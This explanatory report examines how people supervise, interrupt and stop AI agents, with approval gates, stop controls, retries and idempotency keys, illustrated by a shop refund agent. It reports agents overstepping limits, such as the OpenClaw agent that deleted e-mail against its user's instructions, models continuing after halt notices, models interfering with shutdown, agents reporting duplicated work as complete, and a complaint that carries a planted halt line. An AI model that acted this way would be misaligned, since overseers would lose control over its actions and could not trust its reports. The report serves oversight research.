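Suppose the payment prompt contains a message written by the agent: "Customer reports cracked coffee machine, order 4417 verified, full refund of $380 due." A clerk who reads only this message will repeat the agent's mistake, and her approval will add as little as the reviewing agent's did.

A list of an agent's external effects is a good place to start reading a long record, because status reports may reveal little. A manager who read the reports from the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner would have concluded that Turner was slow to answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent took 98 actions in that run, but only two changed anything outside the agent: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A reviewer who looked at only those two actions would have found the problem much faster than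 one who read all the reports.

Anthropic's automated reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent's own messages are withheld so that it can't persuade the reviewer that an action is safe. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions.

Without tool outputs, though, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent found an identifier in a database or made it up. The clerk needs to know this about order 4417, so her screen should show the customer's complaint and the live order record. It can leave out the agent's explanation, at least until she has made a first decision.

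### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest body of data on how people supervise agents at work. Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The data consist of whole sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 separate tool calls from the service that developers use to build their own agents.

| Measure | Less experience or simpler tasks | More experience or harder tasks |
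|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approve everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work that users interrupt | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Developers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. One turn may contain many passes through the loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

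Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to have the user choose between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

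Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve less but monitor more. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. During the study period, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The data also can't show how many dangerous actions went ahead without an interruption. A model made most of the classifications, and Anthropic found that some of these wrongly indicated human involvement.

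Only 0.8% of the developers' tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a gate on irreversible actions would stop the shop's refund agent about twice in 200 actions. But the agent makes ten payments in that many actions, and nearly half of the calls Anthropic studied came from software work, where people can often restore an earlier version. The study also assessed each call in isolation, so it didn't measure harm that develops over several calls.

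### Watching work that the agent now does

If experienced users do approve less and watch more, much depends on how well they watch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives reasons to doubt that people watch well. Citing earlier experiments on attention, she writes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for rare faults, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

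People also lose the skills that supervision requires. Operators who ran a plant by hand knew its current state and what it was likely to do next. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this knowledge, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also sees a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better than a person and then asking the person to judge its decisions, which she calls "an impossible task".

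The shop's clerk would face a milder version of this problem. After a year of approving refunds, she may no longer remember what a normal complaint about a coffee machine looks like, and a new clerk may never have handled one. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The clerk could settle five complaints a day herself, from the customer's message to the payment, which would take perhaps half an hour.

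Refunds are easier to supervise than a chemical plant in one respect, because a complaint can usually wait an hour. The harness can therefore pause the agent whenever an alarm goes off, whereas Bainbridge's hardest cases are processes that nobody can safely shut down, such as an aircraft in flight. The half-hour limit matters less to a programmer whose agent works for 45 seconds at a time than to someone watching an agent overnight.

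### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

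The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first category is AI used for purposes such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and operating critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that refunds kettles would normally not be high-risk, but one that decides who may buy on credit could be, under the first category.

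These duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the provider and the organization using the system have to decide where a person reviews the loop, and they need evidence that the reviewers can do the job.

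### Frequent approval or a few gates

The case for frequent approval is that a person decides on every action before it takes effect, including actions no rule anticipated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

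People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions.

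Results from a third group in the same experiment support using fewer gates. For this group, a model chose ten actions to show, including all seven excessive ones. People in this group blocked 53.9%, not far below the group that saw every action. The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue, because the people who approved every action spent a total of less than two and a half minutes doing so. Some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with that group somewhat less certain.

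Opponents of frequent approval argue that it trains people to click "approve" automatically. Anthropic takes this side in its autonomy study, which advises governments against requiring approval of every action because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run without pauses, but its test with paid testers also supports this view. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, people caught only six that the automated reviewer had allowed.

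That result doesn't justify removing every human gate. The testers saw commands in an unfamiliar project, while the clerk knows the shop and can compare a complaint with an order. Automated review also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

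A few gates with good evidence seem the better choice for the refund agent. The clerk would approve the ten payments, and her screen would show the complaint, the live order record, earlier refunds on the order and any recent change of address. Software would enforce the fixed limits on every action. Each evening she could also read the records of a few randomly chosen complaints, including some that the agent closed without paying, since she would never see those at a payment gate.

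The shop should then measure whether the gate works. Once a day, the harness could add a wrong payment request that it will never carry out and record whether the clerk refuses it. If she refused 15 of 20 wrong requests, her true rate would probably be between 50% and 90%, so the shop would need a few months of tests for a useful estimate. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a system's failures makes operators distrust it. The shop should therefore tell the clerk that the tests exist and reveal each one after she has decided.

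## Stopping a running agent

At an approval gate, the clerk can block a payment before it happens. But if she discovers at noon that the refund agent has been reading the wrong customer database all morning, blocking the next payment isn't enough. She has to intervene while the agent is running, which she can do in four ways.

| Intervention | What happens | When the shop might use it | Remaining problem |
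|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness waits and can later continue from the same point | The clerk wants to check a suspicious order | The context still contains whatever misled the agent |
| Redirect | The agent gets a new instruction and keeps working | A customer now wants a replacement instead of a refund | The model may ignore or misunderstand the instruction |
| Stop | The harness ends the run | The agent is paying the wrong customers | A task may be half finished, and other runs continue |
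| Revoke access | The payment service stops accepting the agent's key | The harness isn't responding | Any other program that uses the same key stops working too |

Redirecting relies on the model to cooperate, while the other three rely on software. A person who types "stop" into a chat with an agent may expect the run to end, but the harness may just pass the message to the model as another instruction to consider.

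### The agent that kept deleting e-mail

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had this problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to February 23, 2026. She had asked the agent, which was running on her Mac mini, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost.

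The agent then proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. Yue replied "do not do that", then "stop, don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", as quoted in *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* on the Czech site Root.cz. The agent kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

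Some accounts say the agent wiped the whole inbox, but in its own message afterwards it mentioned trashing or archiving hundreds of e-mails. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence, though. Krebs on Security (2026) and the other news accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. Her explanation about compaction is plausible, but no one has independently confirmed it.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why Yue's three messages failed to stop it. OpenClaw's software recognizes certain stop phrases without sending them to the model. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw's developers added more phrases in test version 2026.2.24, including "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that", according to its release notes, and the software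 now also ignores punctuation at the end. Two of Yue's messages match these additions, so they probably went to the model as ordinary text when she sent them. The phrase must still be the entire message, so "stop, don't do anything" may not work. A stop button avoids the problem because the software doesn't have to interpret anything.

### Where a stop request waits

When someone presses a stop button, the harness usually records the request and acts on it the next time its code checks for one. If the eight-line loop checked only at line 2, the agent could finish a long model reply and then run the tool the model called before it stopped.

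The Strands Agents software checks for a stop request at four points, called cancellation checkpoints. The table shows how its Python version would handle a stop at different moments of the $38 kettle refund. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| When the clerk presses stop | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing its reply | Discards the partial reply | No payment |
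| The model has requested the payment, but the tool hasn't started | Skips the tool and records an error in its place | No payment |
| The payment tool is running over MCP | Cancels the request and stops, even if the tool's server doesn't confirm | The payment may still go through |
| A payment tool of another kind is running | Lets the tool finish, then stops before the next model call | Payment made, no confirmation e-mail |

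The software records an error for each skipped tool so that the conversation stays valid and a later run can use it. A clerk reading the record should treat an MCP payment as unresolved until she has checked with the bank.

The TypeScript version also checks for a stop request between tools that run one after another. If the model requests ten payments in one reply and the clerk presses stop during the first, the software skips the other nine. But a single tool that makes ten payments in one call would make them all unless its developer had built in checks. Likewise, a tool that trashes hundreds of e-mails at once would need its own checks to stop partway through. Splitting its work into batches of twenty, with a check between batches, would make this possible but slow the tool down.

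In Strands, a stop ends only the current run. The software then clears the stop signal, and the agent can take another request. This is convenient when a user wants to rephrase a question, but in the shop, the program that hands out complaints would start the agent on the next one. The shop's stop button therefore has to close the queue as well. Strands also has a separate interrupt function, which pauses a run for a person's input and then resumes it from the same point.

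Chat messages take a different route. OpenClaw's documentation describes four settings for a message that arrives while the agent is working:

- **Steer** adds the message to the context before the next model call.
- **Followup** holds it until the run ends.
- **Collect** also waits for the run to end, and combines several messages into one.
- **Interrupt** aborts the run and starts a new one with the latest message.

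With the followup or collect setting, an ordinary message asking the agent to stop deleting would reach the model only after the deletions were finished. Steering is faster, but OpenClaw still holds the message until all the tool calls from the current reply are done. It isn't clear which setting Yue's agent used. Replit, which makes a coding agent, gives users separate controls for queuing a message, moving it into the current work, and stopping that work, so users don't have to guess what "stop" will do.

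### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent takes before a stop takes effect is its exposure. It depends on how often the agent acts, how long a person needs to notice the problem, and how long the stop takes to arrive:

further actions = (time to notice + time to deliver the stop) / time between actions

If the agent acts every 5 seconds, and the clerk needs 60 seconds to notice and 10 to deliver the stop, the agent takes (60 + 10) / 5 = 14 more actions. The other rows change one thing at a time.

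| Situation | Further actions |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds to notice, 10 to deliver | 14 |
| Faster delivery, in 1 second | 12 |
| An automatic alarm that notices in 5 seconds | 3 |
| A clerk who looks once an hour (30 minutes on average) | 362 |
| Four agents with the same fault, stopped together | 56 |

Delivering the stop faster helps little here because most of the delay comes from noticing the problem. The result also assumes that the stop works the first time. Yue noticed the problem early enough to reply to the agent's proposal, but her messages failed, so she couldn't deliver the stop until she reached the computer.

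A count of actions doesn't show how much harm they do. If each action trashes 50 e-mails, 14 actions trash 700. In the refund agent's working day, about one action in twenty is a payment, so 14 actions include 0.7 payments on average. If payments are spread randomly through the day, there is about a 51% chance that at least one goes out before the agent stops.

The shop can reduce this risk by holding every payment for two minutes before the harness sends it. A stop that arrives after 70 seconds would then cancel the faulty payment and any that followed it. The delay inconveniences customers very little. While the tool holds a payment, it must return "scheduled", not "paid", so that it doesn't falsely report success.

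### Asking a running model to stop

Sometimes the system that has to stop the agent has no access to the harness. For example, a database may detect that an unknown agent is making too many changes. It could refuse the connection or put a request to stop in the data it returns. That request would be an in-band signal, a message that arrives through a channel the agent already reads.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether models obey such requests. Agents had to check a server's health by running commands that reported its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the test software delivered a notice that the operation had been halted and that any AI agent should issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a message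 in the conversation in the other half. An agent counted as stopped only if it issued no further commands.

Munirathinam later repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and with GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Runs that acknowledged it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
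| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

When the notice to stop came as a message, the two OpenAI models always acknowledged it but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the health check. They typically finished the work, wrote the summary and then mentioned the request to stop. Munirathinam concedes that this may be closer to wrapping up than to defiance. The commands only read data, so they did no damage, but two or three more from an agent deleting files could be serious.

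Gemini's result shows that the failure isn't common to all models. Without a notice, Gemini completed the health check in all ten control runs, so the 16 early stops were a response to the notice. With only 20 runs, its true rate of stopping early could be from 56% to 94%.

Asking an agent not to start worked better than asking it to stop. In a separate experiment, a server showed a notice at login that automated access was prohibited. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, registered the notice in only three runs and withdrew in none of them. GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the notice at login but never obeyed a request to stop during a task, while Gemini did better during the task. Developers need to test both behaviors because they can't infer one from the other.

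Milder notices at login had almost no effect. Agents told to slow down made about as many requests as agents given no notice. When the server issued a warning that agents were supposed to acknowledge before continuing, no agent acknowledged it in any of the 100 runs.

Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop to the harness. A small program scanned each tool output for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one, before the model received the output. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs. The same models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. These figures come from a different task than the server check, so the 23% isn't directly comparable with Gemini's earlier 80%.

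The 120 out of 120 result is expected, because a working program that ends the loop whenever it finds a certain line will always do so. The runs also show that the code handled tool calls from six real models and stopped none of the 60 runs without a notice. The 195 actions that agents took after the notice, when the harness let them decide whether to stop, are more informative.

The study has a single author, small samples, and tasks only a few steps long. Most of the models are also old. The newest appears to be Claude Sonnet 5, one of the five models that stopped in no more than 5 of 20 runs. That is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to older models, but it doesn't show how current flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra would respond.

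Even a model that always obeyed a halt notice in a tool output would be a problem, because developers want agents to ignore instructions hidden in tool outputs, and the notice looks exactly like one. Having the harness scan the outputs for the halt line has a related weakness, since a customer could shut down the refund agent by including that line in a complaint. An unnecessary stop does less harm than a false payment, but the shop would do better to send its stop signal through a channel that customers can't write to.

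### Changing the task partway through

Users often want to change what an agent is doing slightly rather than stop it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such cases called InterruptBench. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including an online shop, a map and a forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an initial request that differed from the real one, and a later message that corrected it by adding a missing requirement, fixing a mistake or removing an unnecessary condition. The researchers checked every task by hand to make sure that the agent needed the later message to solve it.

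The researchers first ran the agent on the initial request alone to count its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. When the message added a requirement, the success rate within 30 further actions ranged from just over 20% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that never received the message met the final requirement in 8% to 13% of tasks. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

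These results don't show how much harm an interruption does, because the researchers didn't include runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. The tasks are hard, so an agent that fails 45% of the time after a change might have failed nearly as often without one. The comparison runs show only that agents often use the new information.

The message occasionally seemed to cause a failure. Mistral Large 3 completed 14 tasks when given only the initial request, but failed 5 of them after receiving an added requirement. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since an agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next.

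In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, another place in the city, instead. It didn't properly change the starting point on the map page, so its answer was based on the old route. In a successful run, the agent edited the field, had the site recalculate the route and then answered. Similarly, if a customer corrects an order number, the refund agent needs to update it and redo the steps that depend on it. If it only acknowledges the correction, the $380 will still go to the wrong card.

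Zou and colleagues also report that smaller models do worse when the message comes late. But their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions tested, which is almost certainly a mistake. Someone should check the finding about smaller models before developers rely on it.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A redirecting message normally waits until the model finishes its current reply, which can take a while. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on an average problem from one of their programming tests. They examined what happens if someone interrupts the model before it has finished reasoning.

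The researchers gave open-weight models mathematics and programming problems, recorded each model's full reasoning, and cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length. At the cut, they inserted one of three interruptions and let the model continue.

| Interruption | Typical failure | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The software ends the reasoning and requires an answer | The model continues reasoning inside the answer | Answers up to ten times as long |
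| The user asks for a faster answer | The model gives up reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly | Accuracy falls by up to 30% on hard problems |
| The user corrects the problem | The model doubts the correction and continues with the old version | Accuracy falls by up to 60% when the correction comes late |

In programming tasks, models that had to answer immediately often kept reasoning in their code comments. The software had formally ended the reasoning, but the user still had to wait and pay for it. A real cancellation, such as Strands', avoids this by closing the connection and discarding the partial reply.

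Doubt about corrections was the main cause of failure in the third case. In one example, the user corrected a range of scores to start at 1 instead of 0. The model's reasoning went back and forth between this correction and the original problem, which contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues reduced such failures by adding a sentence, in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests but not on the hardest mathematics or on programming. The experiment didn't need to consider injected instructions, but in an agent loop the added sentence will make them more convincing if the harness attaches it to messages that don't come from the user.

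Incorporating a correction usually took less reasoning than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original amount. Redirecting a running agent can therefore save money, but restarting it with the corrected request is safer when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

None of these tests involved tools or several turns. Wu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to agents, but they haven't shown it. They also couldn't interrupt closed models in the same way, because the providers' services didn't allow it. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, released in September 2026, now lets users on some connections correct GPT-6 Astra's work before its response ends. It isn't yet known whether Astra handles such corrections better than the models in this experiment.

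### Why a learning agent may avoid interruption

Interruptions can also affect an agent's later behavior if it learns from interrupted runs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyzes this problem using the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which earns more reward. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. The robot loses reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

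Suppose sorting earns 8 points and carrying in a box earns 10, but a person interrupts half of the trips outside, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Trips outside then average 5 points. Whether the robot learns to avoid them depends on how it estimates the value of going outside. Two standard learning methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, move their estimates toward different targets:

Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

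Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the robot's next situation, *Q* is the estimated value of an action in that situation, and *γ* sets the weight of later rewards. Sarsa uses *a*′, the action that actually comes next, even if a person forced it. With *γ* = 1 and no immediate reward for stepping outside, its estimate for going outside averages 10 and 0 and settles near 5, so the robot prefers sorting. Q-learning uses the best action available, whatever happened on that trip. Once the robot has completed enough trips, the Q-learning estimate is 10, and the robot keeps going outside.

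Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa doesn't but can gain it with a small change.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and rewards that stay within fixed limits. The agent must also keep trying every action indefinitely. Interruptions may become more likely over time, but only slowly enough that the agent can still complete those trials. If a person had interrupted every trip from the start, the robot would never have found out that a completed trip earns 10. The guarantee applies to the long run and doesn't limit what the agent does while it is still learning.

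The agents in this report fit those assumptions poorly. A refund agent faces an almost unlimited variety of complaints, and some mistakes, such as a payment to a stranger, can't be undone by trying again. Its model's parameters also don't change during a run, so a stop doesn't train it directly. The risk arises if the developer later trains the model on recorded runs and scores every interrupted run as zero. If the clerk mostly interrupts payments above $100, the training could favor runs that split a large refund into small ones. Common methods for training language models are more like Sarsa than Q-learning because they learn from the score that a run actually received. The developer can leave interrupted runs out of the training data or score them only up to the interruption, though the 2016 proof doesn't cover either choice.

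Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the interruption works. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish their task.

### Stopping the agent from outside the harness

For agents that don't stop when asked, Munirathinam recommends controls outside the loop, such as killing the process, revoking the agent's credentials or cutting its network connection. These controls still work when the harness is waiting for a tool or has a fault.

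Killing the agent's process and revoking its keys affect different parts of the system. Killing the process stops the harness and usually the tools on the same computer, as it did on Yue's Mac mini, but it doesn't recall a payment request that the bank has already accepted or end a job that the agent started on another machine. Revoking the agent's payment key prevents that job from making new payments, but the agent can still send e-mails if it has a separate key for them. Some services accept a temporary pass until it expires, even after someone has revoked the key behind it, so the shop should keep such passes short-lived.

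Revoking an agent's keys is practical only if no other system uses them. If the refund agent shares a payment key with the shop's checkout page, the clerk would have to stop all sales to stop the agent, and she may hesitate. If the agent has its own key, she can revoke it within seconds and keep the shop open.

The shop could give her two buttons that work from a phone. One would tell the harness to end the current run, close the queue and cancel payments still on hold. The other would revoke the agent's payment and e-mail keys if actions continue after she presses the first. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but it is also a sensible precaution for a shop selling kettles.

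The shop should test both buttons on a copy of the system that makes no real payments. The clerk should press the first button at different moments, including while the payment tool is running, and count the actions that follow. She should also try it with two complaints in progress and another in the queue, since stopping one run may leave the others going. If any payment goes out after she presses the second button, the agent has access that nobody listed, and the developer has to find it before restarting the agent.

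## Retrying, resuming and undoing actions

Suppose the refund agent reads the kettle complaint correctly and requests a $38 payment for order 4471. The payment service makes the payment, but the network drops its reply. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and adds "payment request timed out" to the context. The model treats the timeout as a failed payment and requests the payment again.

| Step | At the payment service | In the model's context |
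|---|---|---|
| First request | Pays $38 | "Payment request timed out" |
| Second request | Pays another $38 | "Paid" |
| Final reply | $76 paid in total | One refund of $38, case closed |

The harness reported the timeout accurately, and the loop is meant to try again after a failure. The harm occurred because the timeout message did not show whether the payment had gone through. The model would have received the same message if the request had never reached the payment service, and paying again would then have been right.

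The shop's limit of one payment per order stops the second payment only if the tool counts payments in the payment service's own records. If it instead counts the confirmations it has received, the count is still zero when the second request arrives.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents do this. He built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment, and interfered with one chosen action in each faulty run. A program then used the services' records to count what had actually happened. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models in one minimal harness and three production harnesses. Most of the instructions told the agent to do everything exactly once.

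When an action succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they first checked whether it had succeeded. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. The choice of harness made little difference.

Checking before retrying can still lead to a duplicate when the original request is slow. The agent checks after 10 seconds, finds no payment and pays again, and then the first request goes through at 90 seconds. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. When the network delivered one request twice, no error appeared to prompt the agent to check. The six models had duplicates in 74% of those runs, and Astra did no better than the rest.

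Li proves that waiting longer before checking doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent will pay again within ten minutes if it sees no payment. If the original request goes through after eleven minutes, the customer gets two payments. An agent that waits longer has the same problem when the delay is longer, and one that never pays again leaves some customers unpaid. Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few do. In tests with delays of up to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking got 84% of runs exactly right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

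The strongest models duplicated actions less often when they had no way to look them up (13%) than when they had a reliable lookup (28%). They trusted lookup results that came too early, whereas without a lookup they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

These percentages cover only runs in which Li caused a fault, so they are far higher than the rate a shop would see across all its payments. The shop would also have trouble finding the duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

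### Keys that identify a repeated request

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again, even if the first request was slow or the network delivered the same request twice.

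In Li's ordinary setup, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. He then made every service accept keys for any action that could cause a duplicate, and repeated the test with four models.

| Fault | Runs with duplicates, ordinary services | Runs with duplicates, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action done, service returns an error | 21% | 6% |
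| Request delayed by 90 seconds | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half done | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from how agents used the keys. Among retries of delayed requests, the 432 that reused the original key produced no duplicates. In 56 others, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

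An ordinary program retries by resending the stored request, but a model writes the request again from scratch. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may then not match. If the harness computes the key from the text of the request, "cracked kettle" and "kettle arrived cracked" in the reason field give different keys. The opposite mistake is possible when a customer is owed two identical refunds for two identical kettles, because the requests may get the same key, and the service will then ignore the second.

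The harness should therefore create the key from something the model doesn't write:

```
1  key = complaint_id + item_number
2  save(key, amount, "requested")
3  output = pay(order_number, amount, key)
4  save(key, amount, output)
```

Line 1 builds the key from the shop's complaint and item numbers, so each kettle has its own key and a retry uses the same one. Line 2 saves the intended payment before line 3 sends the request with the key, and line 4 saves the result. If the harness crashes after line 3, the entry still reads "requested", so a clerk knows to check with the payment service. If the second attempt is for $83, a service that follows the convention of the payment company Stripe rejects the request, because the key is already attached to a payment of $38.

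Keys prevent duplicate actions only in services that support them. The shop's e-mail service may not, but a second confirmation e-mail does much less harm than a second payment. Services may also delete old keys, so after a long pause the agent should check whether the original action went through before retrying it.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that they can load again after a crash or a mistake. Some checkpoints hold only the conversation and the progress of the task, others hold the files the agent is working on, and a few hold the whole virtual computer. None of them includes outside systems such as a bank, so loading a checkpoint does not reverse a payment the agent has made.

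*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting the context short, but whether the changes in the world can be undone depends on the actions that caused them.

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint after the refund agent has looked up the order. The agent pays $38, the harness crashes, and the software restores the checkpoint. The restored context ends before the payment, so the agent has no record of it and pays again. This is worse than the lost reply, because the context doesn't even contain a timeout that might prompt the agent to check.

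*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent making a transfer at a simulated bank. The bank recognised repeated requests by their reference number, but the restored model generated a new number, so the bank treated the request as a new transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test is small and uses a single model, Qwen3-32B, but the researchers also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

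Changing when the harness saves its record does not fix this. If the harness saves "paid" after issuing a refund, a crash between the two steps leads to a second refund. If it saves "paid" first, a crash between the steps leaves the customer with nothing while the record shows a completed refund. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tried both orders on 96 small workflows and forced a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows with the first order and 93 with the second.

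Those rates apply only to crashes that fall in the gap and don't measure how often that happens. In the same researchers' larger test of 1,735 ordinary runs, restoring a random checkpoint left an unrecorded outside effect in only 2.3% of runs. Most of those tasks used local files and simulated environments, so the risk is greater for an agent that makes payments all day. Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency guarantees, transactions, or lasting records of external effects. The four lines above combine idempotency guarantees with lasting records, which have to be stored where a restore won't overwrite them.

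### What LangGraph runs again

A planned pause can have the same effect as a crash. LangGraph organises an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes, and it can pause inside a node to wait for a person. According to LangChain, a resumed run restarts the node from its first line, so any code before the pause runs again.

Suppose the shop's developer writes one node that pays the refund and then pauses for the clerk to approve the wording of the e-mail. When she approves it, the node restarts and pays the refund again, so an approval step meant to make the agent safer causes a duplicate payment. LangChain advises developers to put actions like the refund after the pause or in a separate node, and to reread prices, stock and similar data after a long pause.

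A developer can also wrap each action in a unit that LangGraph calls a task. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, when the software resumes, it reads the results of completed tasks from storage instead of running them again. It does rerun any task that started but didn't finish. A payment whose reply was lost counts as unfinished, so it still needs a key or a lookup.

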